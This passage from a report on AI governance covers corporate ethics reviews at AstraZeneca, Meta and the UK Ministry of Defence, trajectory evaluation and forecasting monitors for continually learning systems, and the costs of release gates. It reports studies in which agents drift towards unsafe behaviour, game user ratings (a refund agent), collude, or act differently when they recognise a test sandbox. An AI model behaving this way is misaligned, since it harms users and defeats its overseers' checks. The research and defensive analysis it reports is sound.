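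Responsibility would also be harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines a developer that takes effective steps to prevent racial discrimination, a software company that adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent whose everyday use unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the change but probably knows least about how to detect or prevent it. The law could hold the developer liable because it has the most expertise, but the developer may no longer control what the model learns.

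Regulating companies instead of individual models would not fully solve this, because a developer can follow good procedures before release and still lose control of later changes. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring of individual copies, or for limits on how developers let their models learn. Monitoring could reveal a dangerous change that happened after the release review, but it would also expose what a person had taught their copy.

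## AstraZeneca, Meta and the UK Ministry of Defence: who reviews the ethics of a change

European and Californian law mostly leaves companies to judge whether an update needs a new review. Organisations also differ in who reviews the ethics. The drug company AstraZeneca hired outside auditors, Meta gave most of its product reviews to software, and the UK Ministry of Defence made senior officials in each part of the organisation responsible.

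### AstraZeneca's outside audit

AstraZeneca uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 its board published principles requiring AI to be secure, transparent, fair, accountable and socially beneficial. A year later, the company paid an outside firm to check whether staff were following them. Mökander and Floridi followed the preparations and the audit for 12 months, sitting in on meetings and interviewing 18 people (*Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, 2022). AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship. A confidentiality agreement stops the researchers from naming the auditor, which they describe as a leading professional services firm.

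The audit took 14 weeks. The auditors examined the company's general procedures and looked more closely at selected projects. They read documents and asked open-ended questions, such as what evidence would show that a system was fair. They did not test models or review code and data in detail. This surprised some staff, including one employee who told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?"

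Even this light audit took about 2,000 person-hours, or three or four people working full time. AstraZeneca also had about four full-time staff coordinating its AI governance in 2020 and 2021. A company with 76,000 employees can easily staff one such audit. But if it updated a model every week, 14 versions would reach users during a single audit.

AstraZeneca struggled to decide which systems counted as AI. Its internal auditors worried that a narrow definition would let risks go unnoticed, while some managers and statisticians did not want extra paperwork for methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that their team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company resolved this with examples instead of a definition. An ordinary statistical test in a data analysis is exempt, but an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial is covered.

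The examples helped staff classify their own projects but did not give AstraZeneca a complete list of its AI systems. The auditors therefore relied on the business areas to choose projects for closer examination, and a manager could have offered the best-run ones.

Standards also varied between teams. Many research staff worked with patients' data and thought of risk as harm to patients, while commercial staff thought of risk in terms of money and contracts. AstraZeneca had let each business area design its own procedures. The company took over six months to write the principles and another year to spread them internally, and staff in parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document at the time of the audit.

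Systems from suppliers were even harder to audit, because neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors could fully see the data behind them. If a company reviews only the models it builds, a manager can avoid review by buying one. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (Mökander, Sheth and colleagues, 2022) recommends adding ethical criteria to a company's existing development and purchasing checks. Three of the paper's five authors worked at AstraZeneca. Besides the audit, the company had set up an internal board for high-risk uses and an advisory service for project teams.

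Mökander and Floridi acknowledge that an audit like this can verify that a company has sound procedures, but not what a self-learning system does over time. The maker of Barez's CodeBot, for example, could have documented its training perfectly while the model's refusals weakened.

### Meta's automated reviews

Until 2025, people conducted nearly all of Meta's privacy and integrity reviews, which cover risks such as misuse of personal data, harm to children and the spread of false information. A change to Facebook, Instagram or WhatsApp could not go out until the reviewers had approved it. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (2025) revealed internal plans to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. Under the new process:

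1. The product team fills in a questionnaire about its project.
2. In most cases, an AI system gives an "instant decision" that lists the risks and what the team must do about them.
3. The team itself verifies that it has met the requirements, and launches.

People still review some projects, such as those that have new risks or whose teams want more advice. But human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

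Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. He said some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. Another former employee called faster reviews almost self-defeating, because outside scrutiny of Meta's launches regularly finds problems the company should have taken more seriously. But Katie Harbath, who spent ten years working on public policy at Facebook, thought automation could reduce duplicated work, provided people checked it.

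Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and audited them, and that people would still handle novel and complex issues. It told Fortune (2025) that technology made low-risk decisions more consistent and predictable. However, the documents showed that Meta was considering automation for AI safety and risks to young people, which are hard to call low-risk. They also suggested that its Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products and data in the European Union.

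Krieger's objection applies most strongly to the questionnaire. A team that wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe its project as routine, and the AI system can assess only the team's answers. Software that analyzed the code and the product plan directly would depend less on the team's honesty.

Meta has since moved in that direction. In October 2025 it cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (2026), Michel Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for product, writes that AI now fills in much of the paperwork, scans product proposals, looks for problems while developers are writing code, and suggests solutions. AI usually makes a first pass, and experts check its accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and serious cases.

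Protti does not say whether the experts check every decision or only a sample. The difference is large because Meta conducts tens of thousands of reviews a year. If it conducted 30,000, automated 90% of them, and the software missed a serious risk in 1% of those, 270 serious risks would be missed a year. Experts who rechecked a random 5% of the automated decisions would see only about 14 of them. This would give Meta a rough idea of its error rate, but the other 256 or so changes would go ahead.

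Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" without giving any figures. Meta has published some for content moderation, which is a different task because the software judges posts instead of products. In November 2026 it said that its newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average, while employees warned that automated tools struggled with nuance, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)). Both could be right, since the systems may do worse in some languages despite the better average, and product reviews could have the same problem.

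Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, who work for the campaign group EPIC, argue in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (2025) that a model trained on Meta's past reviews would learn to approve the sort of products Meta has approved before. This is a good reason not to use past approvals as the standard. They also claim that AI cannot identify new risks because it only reproduces patterns. That goes too far, since a model can work through who might be harmed by an unfamiliar product.

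They also give an example of human review failing. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved guidelines that allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, so restoring human reviewers would not have prevented this. EPIC wants regulators to require risk assessments and companies to publish them. Meta already has privacy obligations to the US government but disputes who may enforce them. Its lawyer has argued that a federal court, not the Federal Trade Commission, has exclusive jurisdiction over its $5 billion privacy settlement (Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*).

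### When the UK Ministry of Defence repeats an ethics assessment

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) is a binding policy that covers everything from office software to weapons. A team must assess the ethical risks when a project begins, and again whenever a material change to its scope or outputs suggests that the overall risk has changed. A training card produced with the ministry's research laboratory, *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, gives examples of material changes:

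- An update significantly alters what the system does or introduces new learning capabilities.
- The system moves from non-operational to operational use.
- The system enters a new operational environment with different legal or ethical implications.

The card is not binding, but its examples make "material" much easier to apply. Adding a learning capability is a particularly good trigger because staff can recognise it without measurement and before the system has learned anything harmful. But this trigger occurs only once. Afterwards, the policy requires staff to monitor performance and test each update for both old and new behaviours, including signs of catastrophic forgetting. It also requires them to manage ethical risks throughout the system's life, but it does not specify how much a system may learn before they must repeat the full assessment. A fixed date for reassessment, like the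 one for Anthropic's Risk Reports, would help.

A change of setting can matter even if the model stays the same. Suppose the ministry has software that labels vehicles in archive photographs, and a unit wants to use it to help choose targets. The weights and accuracy score would be the same, but a mistake could kill someone. The policy requires the unit to re-examine how people control the system and who is responsible for it.

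The assessment produces a risk rating, which determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, a senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the investment approvals committee |
| Moderate or minor | The part of the ministry running the project, which may delegate the decision |

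The rating is for residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This means ministers don't have to approve every well-protected system, but a dangerous project can go to too junior a reviewer if a safeguard isn't working. Anthropic, for example, wrongly believed that its bioweapon filters covered its contractors' conversations. Reviewers should therefore test a safeguard before they lower a rating because of it.

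Each main part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects have proper ethical checks. The policy recommends that large or ethically risky projects also have an ethics manager and an independent way to check the work. The ethics manager may hold another job, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough. When a system moves from development to operational use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. If a system in use starts to behave unacceptably, staff must withdraw it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

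The policy's cover note calls many of these requirements an "aiming point", because the supporting tools were still being developed. The officers were then still working out how to find the resources, according to the *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024*. The ministry has not published its detailed risk assessment toolkit (*Supporting Resources*), so outsiders cannot see how a team would rate a new learning capability.

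### Four kinds of reviewer

These organisations used or combined four kinds of reviewer. The table gives a rough comparison.

| Reviewer | Independence | Knowledge of the system | Speed | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | Highest, though the company usually pays | Limited by access | Months | Good within one audit |
| Central board | Outside the team but inside the organisation | Depends on what the team presents | Days or weeks | Good, if it records its reasons |
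| Reviewer inside the team | Lowest | Highest | Hours or days | Varies between teams |
| Automated screening | Depends on who writes the rules | Depends on what it can read | Minutes | Highest |

The main argument for outside reviewers, made by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues in *Auditing LLMs*, is that an independent auditor can be more objective. But outside auditors tend to know less about the team's work. A reviewer who attends the team's meetings hears about a questionable choice of training data as soon as somebody proposes it, while an outside auditor may never hear about it. That reviewer also has lunch with the developers and may share their deadline, which can make it harder to object. Reporting to someone outside the team would reduce that pressure. It also matters who can dismiss the reviewer, as the dispute over OpenAI's safety researchers showed.

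Because an automated system applies its rules consistently, a gap in them will let through every product with the same problem, whereas a tired human reviewer may let through only one. The gap is at least easy to fix everywhere once someone has found it.

There is very little evidence on which arrangement prevents the most harm. Mökander and Floridi studied how AstraZeneca conducted its audit but chose not to measure whether its AI systems behaved better afterwards. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), based on interviews with 34 people in seven countries, found that ethics audits tend to lack both measures of success and external reporting. Meta is well placed to produce better evidence. It could have human reviewers and the AI system independently assess the same random sample of changes, then follow the products for a year and count the problems each had missed.

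### An assistant that starts to learn from health conversations

A hypothetical company runs a chat assistant that answers questions about symptoms and medicines. It stores the conversations but has so far kept the model frozen. It now wants to retrain the model every week on those conversations, rewarding answers that users rate as helpful.

**Automated screening** comes first. If the questionnaire asks whether the change uses health data, the software can immediately list requirements for consent, deletion and users under 18. But if it asks only whether the product *collects* new data, the team can truthfully answer no, and the change may pass as low-risk. The company can avoid this by sending every new learning capability to a person for review, as the defence ministry's training card suggests. Software can then enforce the rules people set. *PrivacyLib* (Nagabhairava, Roth and colleagues,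 2026) describes privacy controls that Meta applies when programs access data. A similar control could stop the training program from reading conversations without consent.

A reviewer inside the team would probably notice the problem with using user ratings as the reward. A user with chest pain may rate a reassuring answer highly within a minute. If that user has a heart attack the next day, the company will probably never find out, and the model will have learned to reassure people. The reviewer can suggest a different reward before training starts, when it is still easy to change.

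**A central board** would decide whether the company should learn from these conversations. It might limit the training to adults who opt in, forbid any use of the data for advertising and reconsider the decision after three months. Seriously ill people may be less willing to opt in, though, and the assistant would then learn least about the people who need it most. The board cannot examine every weekly version, so it would have to set limits for the automated tests to enforce.

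**An outside auditor** would check whether the company had met the board's conditions. An audit like AstraZeneca's could confirm that a consent procedure existed, but it could miss a software fault that let other people's conversations into the training data. To find such a fault, the auditor would need to compare the training data with the consent records and test the model.

Formal consent may not be enough either. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji write that Meta's AI app published users' questions, including one about a skin rash, on a public feed, and that many users did not realise others could see them. The feed would have passed a functional test, because it published what its designers intended.

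Another of the defence ministry's training cards, *How can the MOD AI Principles help me*, encourages teams to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. For the health assistant, answering most questions takes both a test suite and judgement.

| Question | What a test can measure | What a person must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Does it reveal one user's condition to another? | How often testers can extract invented patient details planted in the training data | How much risk of a leak is acceptable |
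| Does it reassure people who need a doctor? | Its answers to a fixed set of cases written by clinicians | How many needless appointments are worth one emergency caught |
| Does it serve some groups worse? | Differences in accuracy between groups | Whether to block an update that helps most users but widens a gap |
| Did users agree to the training? | Whether each conversation has a consent record | Whether users understood what they were agreeing to |
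| Should the company use these conversations at all? | Nothing directly | Whether the benefit justifies the intrusion |

Even when a test finds no leaks, a board still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If testers try 3,000 times to extract the planted details and fail every time, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 1,000 leaks in a million similar attempts. The board might accept that risk for details about hay fever but not for details about HIV.

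## Trajectory evaluation: testing how a system may change between reviews

A board, an auditor or an automated gate needs a specific version to approve. Suppose a company gives a million users an assistant, and each copy learns separately from its user. After a week there are a million different assistants, and none is the one the company tested. If a full set of tests took one hour on one machine, testing every copy once a week would keep about 6,000 machines running continuously, and each result would start to go out of date at the user's next message.

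Pacchiardi and colleagues propose evaluating how the system changes. Before release, evaluators would let many copies learn under controlled conditions and map the ways they develop. After release, a forecasting program would estimate how each user's copy is likely to change. Their paper doesn't test this approach, so the evidence has to come from other researchers' experiments.

### From internal state to behavioural profile

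Each interaction changes a learning system's internal state *z*, including its memories and weights:

*z*_new = *U*(*z*_old, *x*, *y*, *r*)

Here *x* is the input, *y* the system's output, *r* the feedback it receives and *U* its update rule. In a system with a memory, *U* might add a note to a file. In one that changes its weights, *U* is a training step. Two copies that start with the same state and rule diverge when their users supply different inputs and feedback. The system also influences what it learns next. An assistant that suggests a risky shortcut may get a follow-up question about it, and an agent's choice of tools partly determines what it learns from.

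The state can contain billions of numbers, so evaluators summarise it in a behavioural profile *b*, a much shorter list of scores. Some scores measure capabilities, such as skill at finding security holes. Others measure propensities, or what the system tends to do, such as refusing or flattering. Over six months, Barez's imaginary CodeBot might go from 30% to 45% on a hacking test while its refusal rate falls from 98% to 80%. The series of profiles is the system's trajectory.

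The profile leaves out individual facts, such as a memorised password, and the tools and permissions a user has granted. A copy can therefore become more dangerous without its profile changing, for example when its user connects it to a bank account. Evaluators have to track such changes separately.

### Long simulated use in a sandbox

The proposed sandbox would work as follows:

1. Evaluators start many copies from the state they plan to release.
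2. They put each copy through a long series of sessions. The inputs can come from scripts, including attacks, from simulated users who react to the answers, or from the system's own choices about what to do next.
3. Each copy receives feedback and learns from it as it would in real use.
4. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause learning and test the copy's capabilities and propensities.
5. They record the profile, switch learning back on and continue.

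Pausing learning during tests deals with Barez's concern that a system may otherwise learn to pass them. The completed runs give an estimate of how often ordinary use leads to a bad profile and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one.

Some of the infrastructure for trajectory evaluation exists. *SCLATE* (2026) describes a scheduler that compresses month-long scenarios for agents into hours while keeping events in order. The benchmark by Asawa and colleagues can change the environment partway through a series of tasks, so that a system must adapt again. Evaluators could add safety tests to both whenever a run pauses.

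Realistic experience is hard to produce in a sandbox. The post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a developer could build a synthetic memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect that form over months of use. A capable model may also recognise the sandbox and behave differently in it.

### A monitor that forecasts

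The sandbox also produces training data for a monitor. Each example contains a copy's state, the interactions that followed and the profile that evaluators later measured. The monitor is a separate model that learns to predict the profile from the state and the interactions. Once a copy is in use, the monitor might estimate the chance that its refusal rate will fall below 90% within 20 sessions. It should also warn when a copy is becoming hard to predict. Longer forecasts are harder because the copy's answers affect what its user asks next.

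Researchers have tried forecasting in simpler settings. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence builds up in its context. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) tests forecasters that read a set of training data and estimate how likely it is to make a model misbehave. A company like Cursor could use such a forecast to screen data before an update, though forecasting the effects of one training run is easier than forecasting those of months of personal learning.

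Even an accurate monitor would raise many false alarms. Suppose one copy in 1,000 is heading for trouble, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among a million copies, it would raise about 900 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct. Staff could not investigate them all, and trying to would mean reading many people's private conversations. The first response therefore has to be automatic and cause little disruption, such as pausing learning in the flagged copies.

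### Small differences that grow

A forecast relies on similar copies developing in similar ways. Copies of a chaotic system diverge, because a small initial difference δ grows to roughly δ*e*^(λ*k*) after *k* steps, where the Lyapunov exponent λ is positive. If the difference doubles every session, an error of 0.1% in measuring the state exceeds 100% after ten sessions. Measuring the state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten sessions. Weather forecasters face the same limit, although they understand the physics well.

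*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much one event can matter. The researchers ran a customer-service agent with a memory through 100 rounds of simulated conversations. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. In the preceding ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn good ratings. A copy that never met that customer might have stayed safe for longer. The researchers used only ten test queries at each check, so the size of the collapse is uncertain.

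This sudden change does not establish chaos in the mathematical sense. Direct evidence of chaos is limited to text generation. *Chaos in reason* (2026) found that a tiny difference between two runs of a reasoning model can stay hidden until the runs choose different tokens, after which they diverge quickly. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the growth rate of such differences over generated text as unmeasured. Answers with different wording can also reflect the same behaviour. For example, two answers can both be refusals without sharing a sentence.

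### Several stable end states

The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states that it settles into and tends not to leave. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a game with this property in *Alignment Tipping Process*. Eight AI agents each decide whether to collude. In one version, if at least four collude, each colluder's capital grows by 20%. If fewer do, the colluders lose 20%, and everyone else's capital stays the same.

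One or two colluding agents lose money and have a reason to stop, but once four collude, the others gain by joining them. "Nobody colludes" and "everybody colludes" are therefore both stable, and a sandbox that always began with one or two colluders might reach only the harmless outcome. In the experiments, collusion rose when two or four colluders were enough to make it profitable, while early failures discouraged it when the game required six or eight.

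Conversations between models also settle into patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on controversial topics. Each model's debates ended in a characteristic range of style and content, whatever the topic. They also cite an Anthropic finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved through philosophy and mutual gratitude towards exchanges of symbols. These results come from single conversations, so they provide little evidence about how a system would change over months of learning.

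A single bad sandbox run proves that a bad end state exists, but safe runs can't rule one out, however many there are. If 300 runs all end safely, the true rate of bad endings could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 copies in a million. That limit holds only if the simulated users resemble the real ones, and a real attacker will deliberately search for the rare path that ends badly.

### Designing systems that are easier to forecast

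Pacchiardi and colleagues regard both obstacles as things to measure in today's systems, and suggest that developers choose learning methods that avoid them. They have not tested these designs:

- **Gated adaptation** stops a copy from accumulating more experience than the monitor can reliably forecast. If forecasts hold for ten sessions, learning stops by the tenth and resumes only after a check.
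- A **circuit-breaker** pauses or reverses learning when the monitor loses track of a copy, or when the copy approaches a region that the sandbox never explored.
- A **contractive update rule** brings similar states closer together. If each step shrinks the difference between two copies by 10%, only 12% of it remains after 20 steps with the same inputs.
- **The system's own objective** also matters. Curiosity makes a system explore more but harder to predict, while avoiding surprise steadies it but may trap it in a bad end state.

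Contraction also erases useful lessons, so a preference that a user taught the assistant 20 steps ago would have mostly faded. Gating is more practical because a company can begin with a short limit and extend it as evidence accumulates. However, a sudden change like the refund agent's could happen within the limit, so the company would also need a circuit-breaker.

A circuit-breaker that reverses learning needs a saved state to return to. If each user's copy has its own weights, the company would have to store earlier checkpoints of every copy.

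*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* makes a related distinction between bounded updates and unbounded ones, which can take a system arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested. It suggests that companies may keep agents with unbounded updates for internal use and release tested snapshots of them. Customers' versions would then go through an ordinary pre-release review, but the company's own staff would still work with untested ones.

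### Would simpler methods be enough?

Pacchiardi and colleagues answer several objections, including that output filters already catch harmful answers. They agree that filters remain useful for clearly harmful content, but expect them to miss new habits or catch them too late. The refund agent supports this, because a polite message granting a refund contains nothing for a filter to block.

Another objection is that companies already explore possible behaviour by attacking a model and fine-tuning it before release. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that the aim is similar, but note that these tests don't cover what a particular copy later experiences. They also reject the traditional online-learning practice of running every test after every step, because it suits only systems with a few defined tasks.

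Some critics think advance testing is impossible because users build agents in ways the developer never considered. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that these agents also learn, so testing them must include trajectory evaluation.

The hardest objection to answer is that every general-purpose learner may turn out to be chaotic or to have hidden end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can settle this, which is true but of little help to a company that wants to release such a system now. If the objection is right, the company would have to keep the system's learning within very short limits or return to shared versions that it can test.

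### How learning through memory erodes safety

Shao and colleagues showed that ordinary, harmless experience can make an agent less safe even when its weights never change. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of real software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code. Its refusal rate was 99.4% without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

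In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to agents that had collected experience from harmless web tasks. Memories of those tasks made the prompt longer, so the researchers tested whether the added length could explain the agents' unsafe behavior. In this control test, they replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

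| Model | Before learning | With memories | Same length, no memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories caused most of the increase. They recorded how to complete tasks but contained no examples of when to stop, which made the agents more inclined to act. Retrieving more memories at a time made this worse. Safety was still declining in runs of more than 800 steps. Adding memories of refusals made attacks succeed less often, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

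Actively correcting a system's memory may work better than adding safety instructions to its prompt. *MemEvoBench* (2026) found this when it tested nine models with misleading memories. It also found that biased user feedback made the problem worse over time.

### How learning through weights erodes safety

Weight updates seem to erode safety more gradually. Shao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models for 200 steps on coding problems the models set for themselves, and tested them every ten steps. Safety declined steadily, although the method did not require any harmful material.

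Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, complied with 5.8% of 240 harmful requests before training and 33.5% afterwards, averaged over the six possible task orders. Training on code alone raised its compliance rate by 22.9 percentage points.

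The final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order of the same three tasks, so a monitor would need to know the order of a copy's experiences as well as their content. But repeating one order with three random seeds gave a standard deviation of only 2.5 points. Small random differences did not grow into large ones over three tasks, which is mildly encouraging for forecasting.

These experiments used supervised training on example answers and models much smaller than today's leading ones. They show that harmless weight updates can weaken refusals, as Barez predicted for CodeBot, but they don't show how fast this would happen in a product like Composer, which learns from rewards.

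### Which other safeguards have researchers tried?

Barez's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several safeguards but describes none as fully developed. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds another, regular character training, which teaches a model a stable set of values and manners.

| Proposal | Tried so far |
|---|---|
| Drift bounds: re-evaluate a model that moves too far from its tested state | In part, as limits on drift during training |
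| Update logs: record what the system learned | Yes, for rules stored as text |
| Separation: keep safety behaviour in parts that do not learn | In part, since many products update only some weights |
| Internal checks: confirm that the mechanisms behind refusals survive | Yes, in small models, with poor results |
| Character training before each daily redeployment | No, only related kinds of safety training |

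The size of the change in a model's weights is a poor measure of distance for a drift bound. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) measured the rate of unsafe answers in Korean after harmless fine-tuning. The rate rose by 14.1 points in one run, while random weight changes of the same size had no detectable effect. Applying only a quarter of the fine-tuning update still raised the rate by 4 points on average. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for limiting changes in both the weights and the activations, which are the signals inside the network as it runs.

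Behavioural measures are more relevant, but noisy. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a misalignment rate that rises from 0.4% to 0.9%. On 1,000 prompts, that would be nine bad answers instead of four, which could easily be chance. Before a company sets a limit, it needs to know how much two samples from the same model differ.

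Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested a related method that penalises a model during training if its outputs on 500 safety-related examples differ from the original model's. They compared it with training on correct answers to the same examples, where the correct answers included both refusals and helpful replies. The table shows averages over three task orders.

| Training | Llama: harmful requests met | Llama: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests met | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
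|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| Tasks only | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Tasks and drift penalty | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Tasks and safety examples | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |

The penalty almost completely prevented the loss of safety in Llama. It worked in Mistral too, but Mistral was unsafe to begin with and stayed that way. A drift bound can only preserve the safety a model already has, so the first evaluation still matters. Developers could also control what goes into an update. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* that the training examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that push the model to change its weights most, damaged safety most. Filtering them out preserved much more safety with little loss of performance.

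Update logs are easiest to use when the system stores what it learns as text. *Training-Free Continual Learning for Multimodal Forecasting via Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a forecasting system that keeps its lessons as written guidance. A reviewer can compare two versions of the guidance line by line. A new version replaces the old one only if it does better on data held back for testing. In one completed cycle, an update repaired forecasts of search trends but made forecasts for commodities and currencies slightly worse, so the researchers recommended using it only for search trends. A log of weight updates can record the training data, but a reviewer cannot read what the model learned from that data.

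Separating the stable parts from the learning parts is already common. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) reports that large deployments almost always update small added layers or a selection of existing ones, to limit forgetting. But refusals still weakened when Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained only small added layers. In the memory experiments, the agents became less safe even though all the weights were frozen, because what they had learned changed how the frozen part behaved. Barez has in mind a stricter separation that confines safety behaviour to the stable part, but nobody yet knows how to build a general-purpose model that way.

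Internal checks appeal to Barez because developers could run them on every update and might catch a failing mechanism before behaviour changes. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's activations, so Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured how closely that direction matched the original after further training. In Mistral, the match was 0.74 after training on the tasks alone and 0.72 after training that included safety examples, where 1 is a perfect match. The first model complied with 70% of harmful requests and the second with 1%, so a check on this direction could not have told them apart. A check on many features might do better, but for now developers need to test behaviour as well.

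Safety training is currently among the last things a developer does before release, but a system that learns in use keeps changing afterwards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes a hypothetical cycle like Cursor's, with a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment so that safety training comes last again. Jackson and colleagues describe no such step for Composer. Cursor would have to repeat the training four or five times a day to cover every version.

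The closest experiments give mixed results. When Shao and colleagues added a short round of safety training after a model had trained itself, its safety score rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original score. The safety examples in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study had a much stronger effect, but Llama then refused about a quarter of the harmless requests that looked dangerous. Combining the examples with the drift penalty cut that to 10.5%, and Llama still complied with only 1.4% of harmful requests. The combination is therefore a sensible starting point for a trial, which would need to run for months because the effect of several hundred rounds of training is hard to predict from three.

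## What release reviews cost in time and money

Like any release review, a trial like that would take work and money, delay good updates, and could still miss bad ones that cause harm. More work and longer delays usually mean less harm, but how much of either is worthwhile depends heavily on how often the product changes.

### When a gate pays

A release gate pays when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its running cost plus the value lost to delay:

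*q* × *s* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *q*) × *V* × *d*

Here *q* is the chance that an update has a serious fault, *s* is the share of such faults that the gate catches, and *H* is the harm such a fault would do if released. *C* is the cost of the review, *V* is the value of having a good update a day sooner, and *d* is the delay in days. The loss from delay includes only good updates, because nobody loses by waiting for a bad one.

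The table applies the rule to two imaginary products, one updated every three months and the other every five hours. All the numbers in it are invented, though AstraZeneca's audit took about 2,000 hours of work, which would cost $200,000 at $100 an hour. Both products improve by the same amount over a year, so each update to the fast product is worth far less than an update to the slow one.

| | Slow product, full review | Fast product, full review | Fast product, automatic tests |
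|---|---|---|---|
| Updates a year | 4 | 1,752 | 1,752 |
| Chance of a serious fault | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of faults caught | 60% | 60% | 30% |
| Harm from a released fault | $20 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| **Expected harm prevented** | $600,000 | $1,200 | $600 |
| Cost of the review | $200,000 | $200,000 | $300 |
| Delay | 10 days | 10 days | 1 hour |
| Value of a good update per day | $20,000 | $46 | $46 |
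| **Value lost to delay** | $190,000 | $460 | $2 |
| **Net result per update** | +$210,000 | −$199,260 | +$298 |

For the slow product, the full review is worth its cost if the chance of a serious fault is above about 3.3%. Reviewing every update of the fast product this way would cost $350 million a year. Automatic tests are easily worth their cost, but they miss about 1.2 serious faults a year, which do $2.5 million of harm. Adding a full review every quarter would cost $800,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented a third of that harm, while monthly reviews would have to prevent nearly all of it.

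A quick rollback makes *H* smaller. OpenAI took about a day to roll back its flattering ChatGPT update. The rollback stopped further harm but didn't help people who had already acted on bad advice.

The rule's result also depends on whose costs and benefits are counted. The company pays for the review and loses revenue during the delay, while users and strangers bear much of the harm. If the maker of the slow product expected to bear only a fifth of the harm, the review would save it $120,000 and cost it $390,000, so it would skip a review that was worth having. Some objections can't be settled by weighing costs and benefits. If people never agreed to let a company train on their medical questions, the value of the updates doesn't make up for the lack of consent.

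### How many tests are enough

Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of requests. The chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a single failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model passes all *n* tests, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 prompts, and a product with a million requests a day could still fail almost 100 times daily. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's can produce 1,752 checkpoints a year, and repeating the test for each one would take about 53 million prompts.

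A gate that allows no failures will also reject many good models. A model that fails once in 30,000 requests fails a third as often as the limit allows, but it has a 63% chance of failing at least one of the 30,000 test prompts. Allowing one failure at the same confidence takes about 47,000 prompts and raises this model's chance of passing from 37% to 53%.

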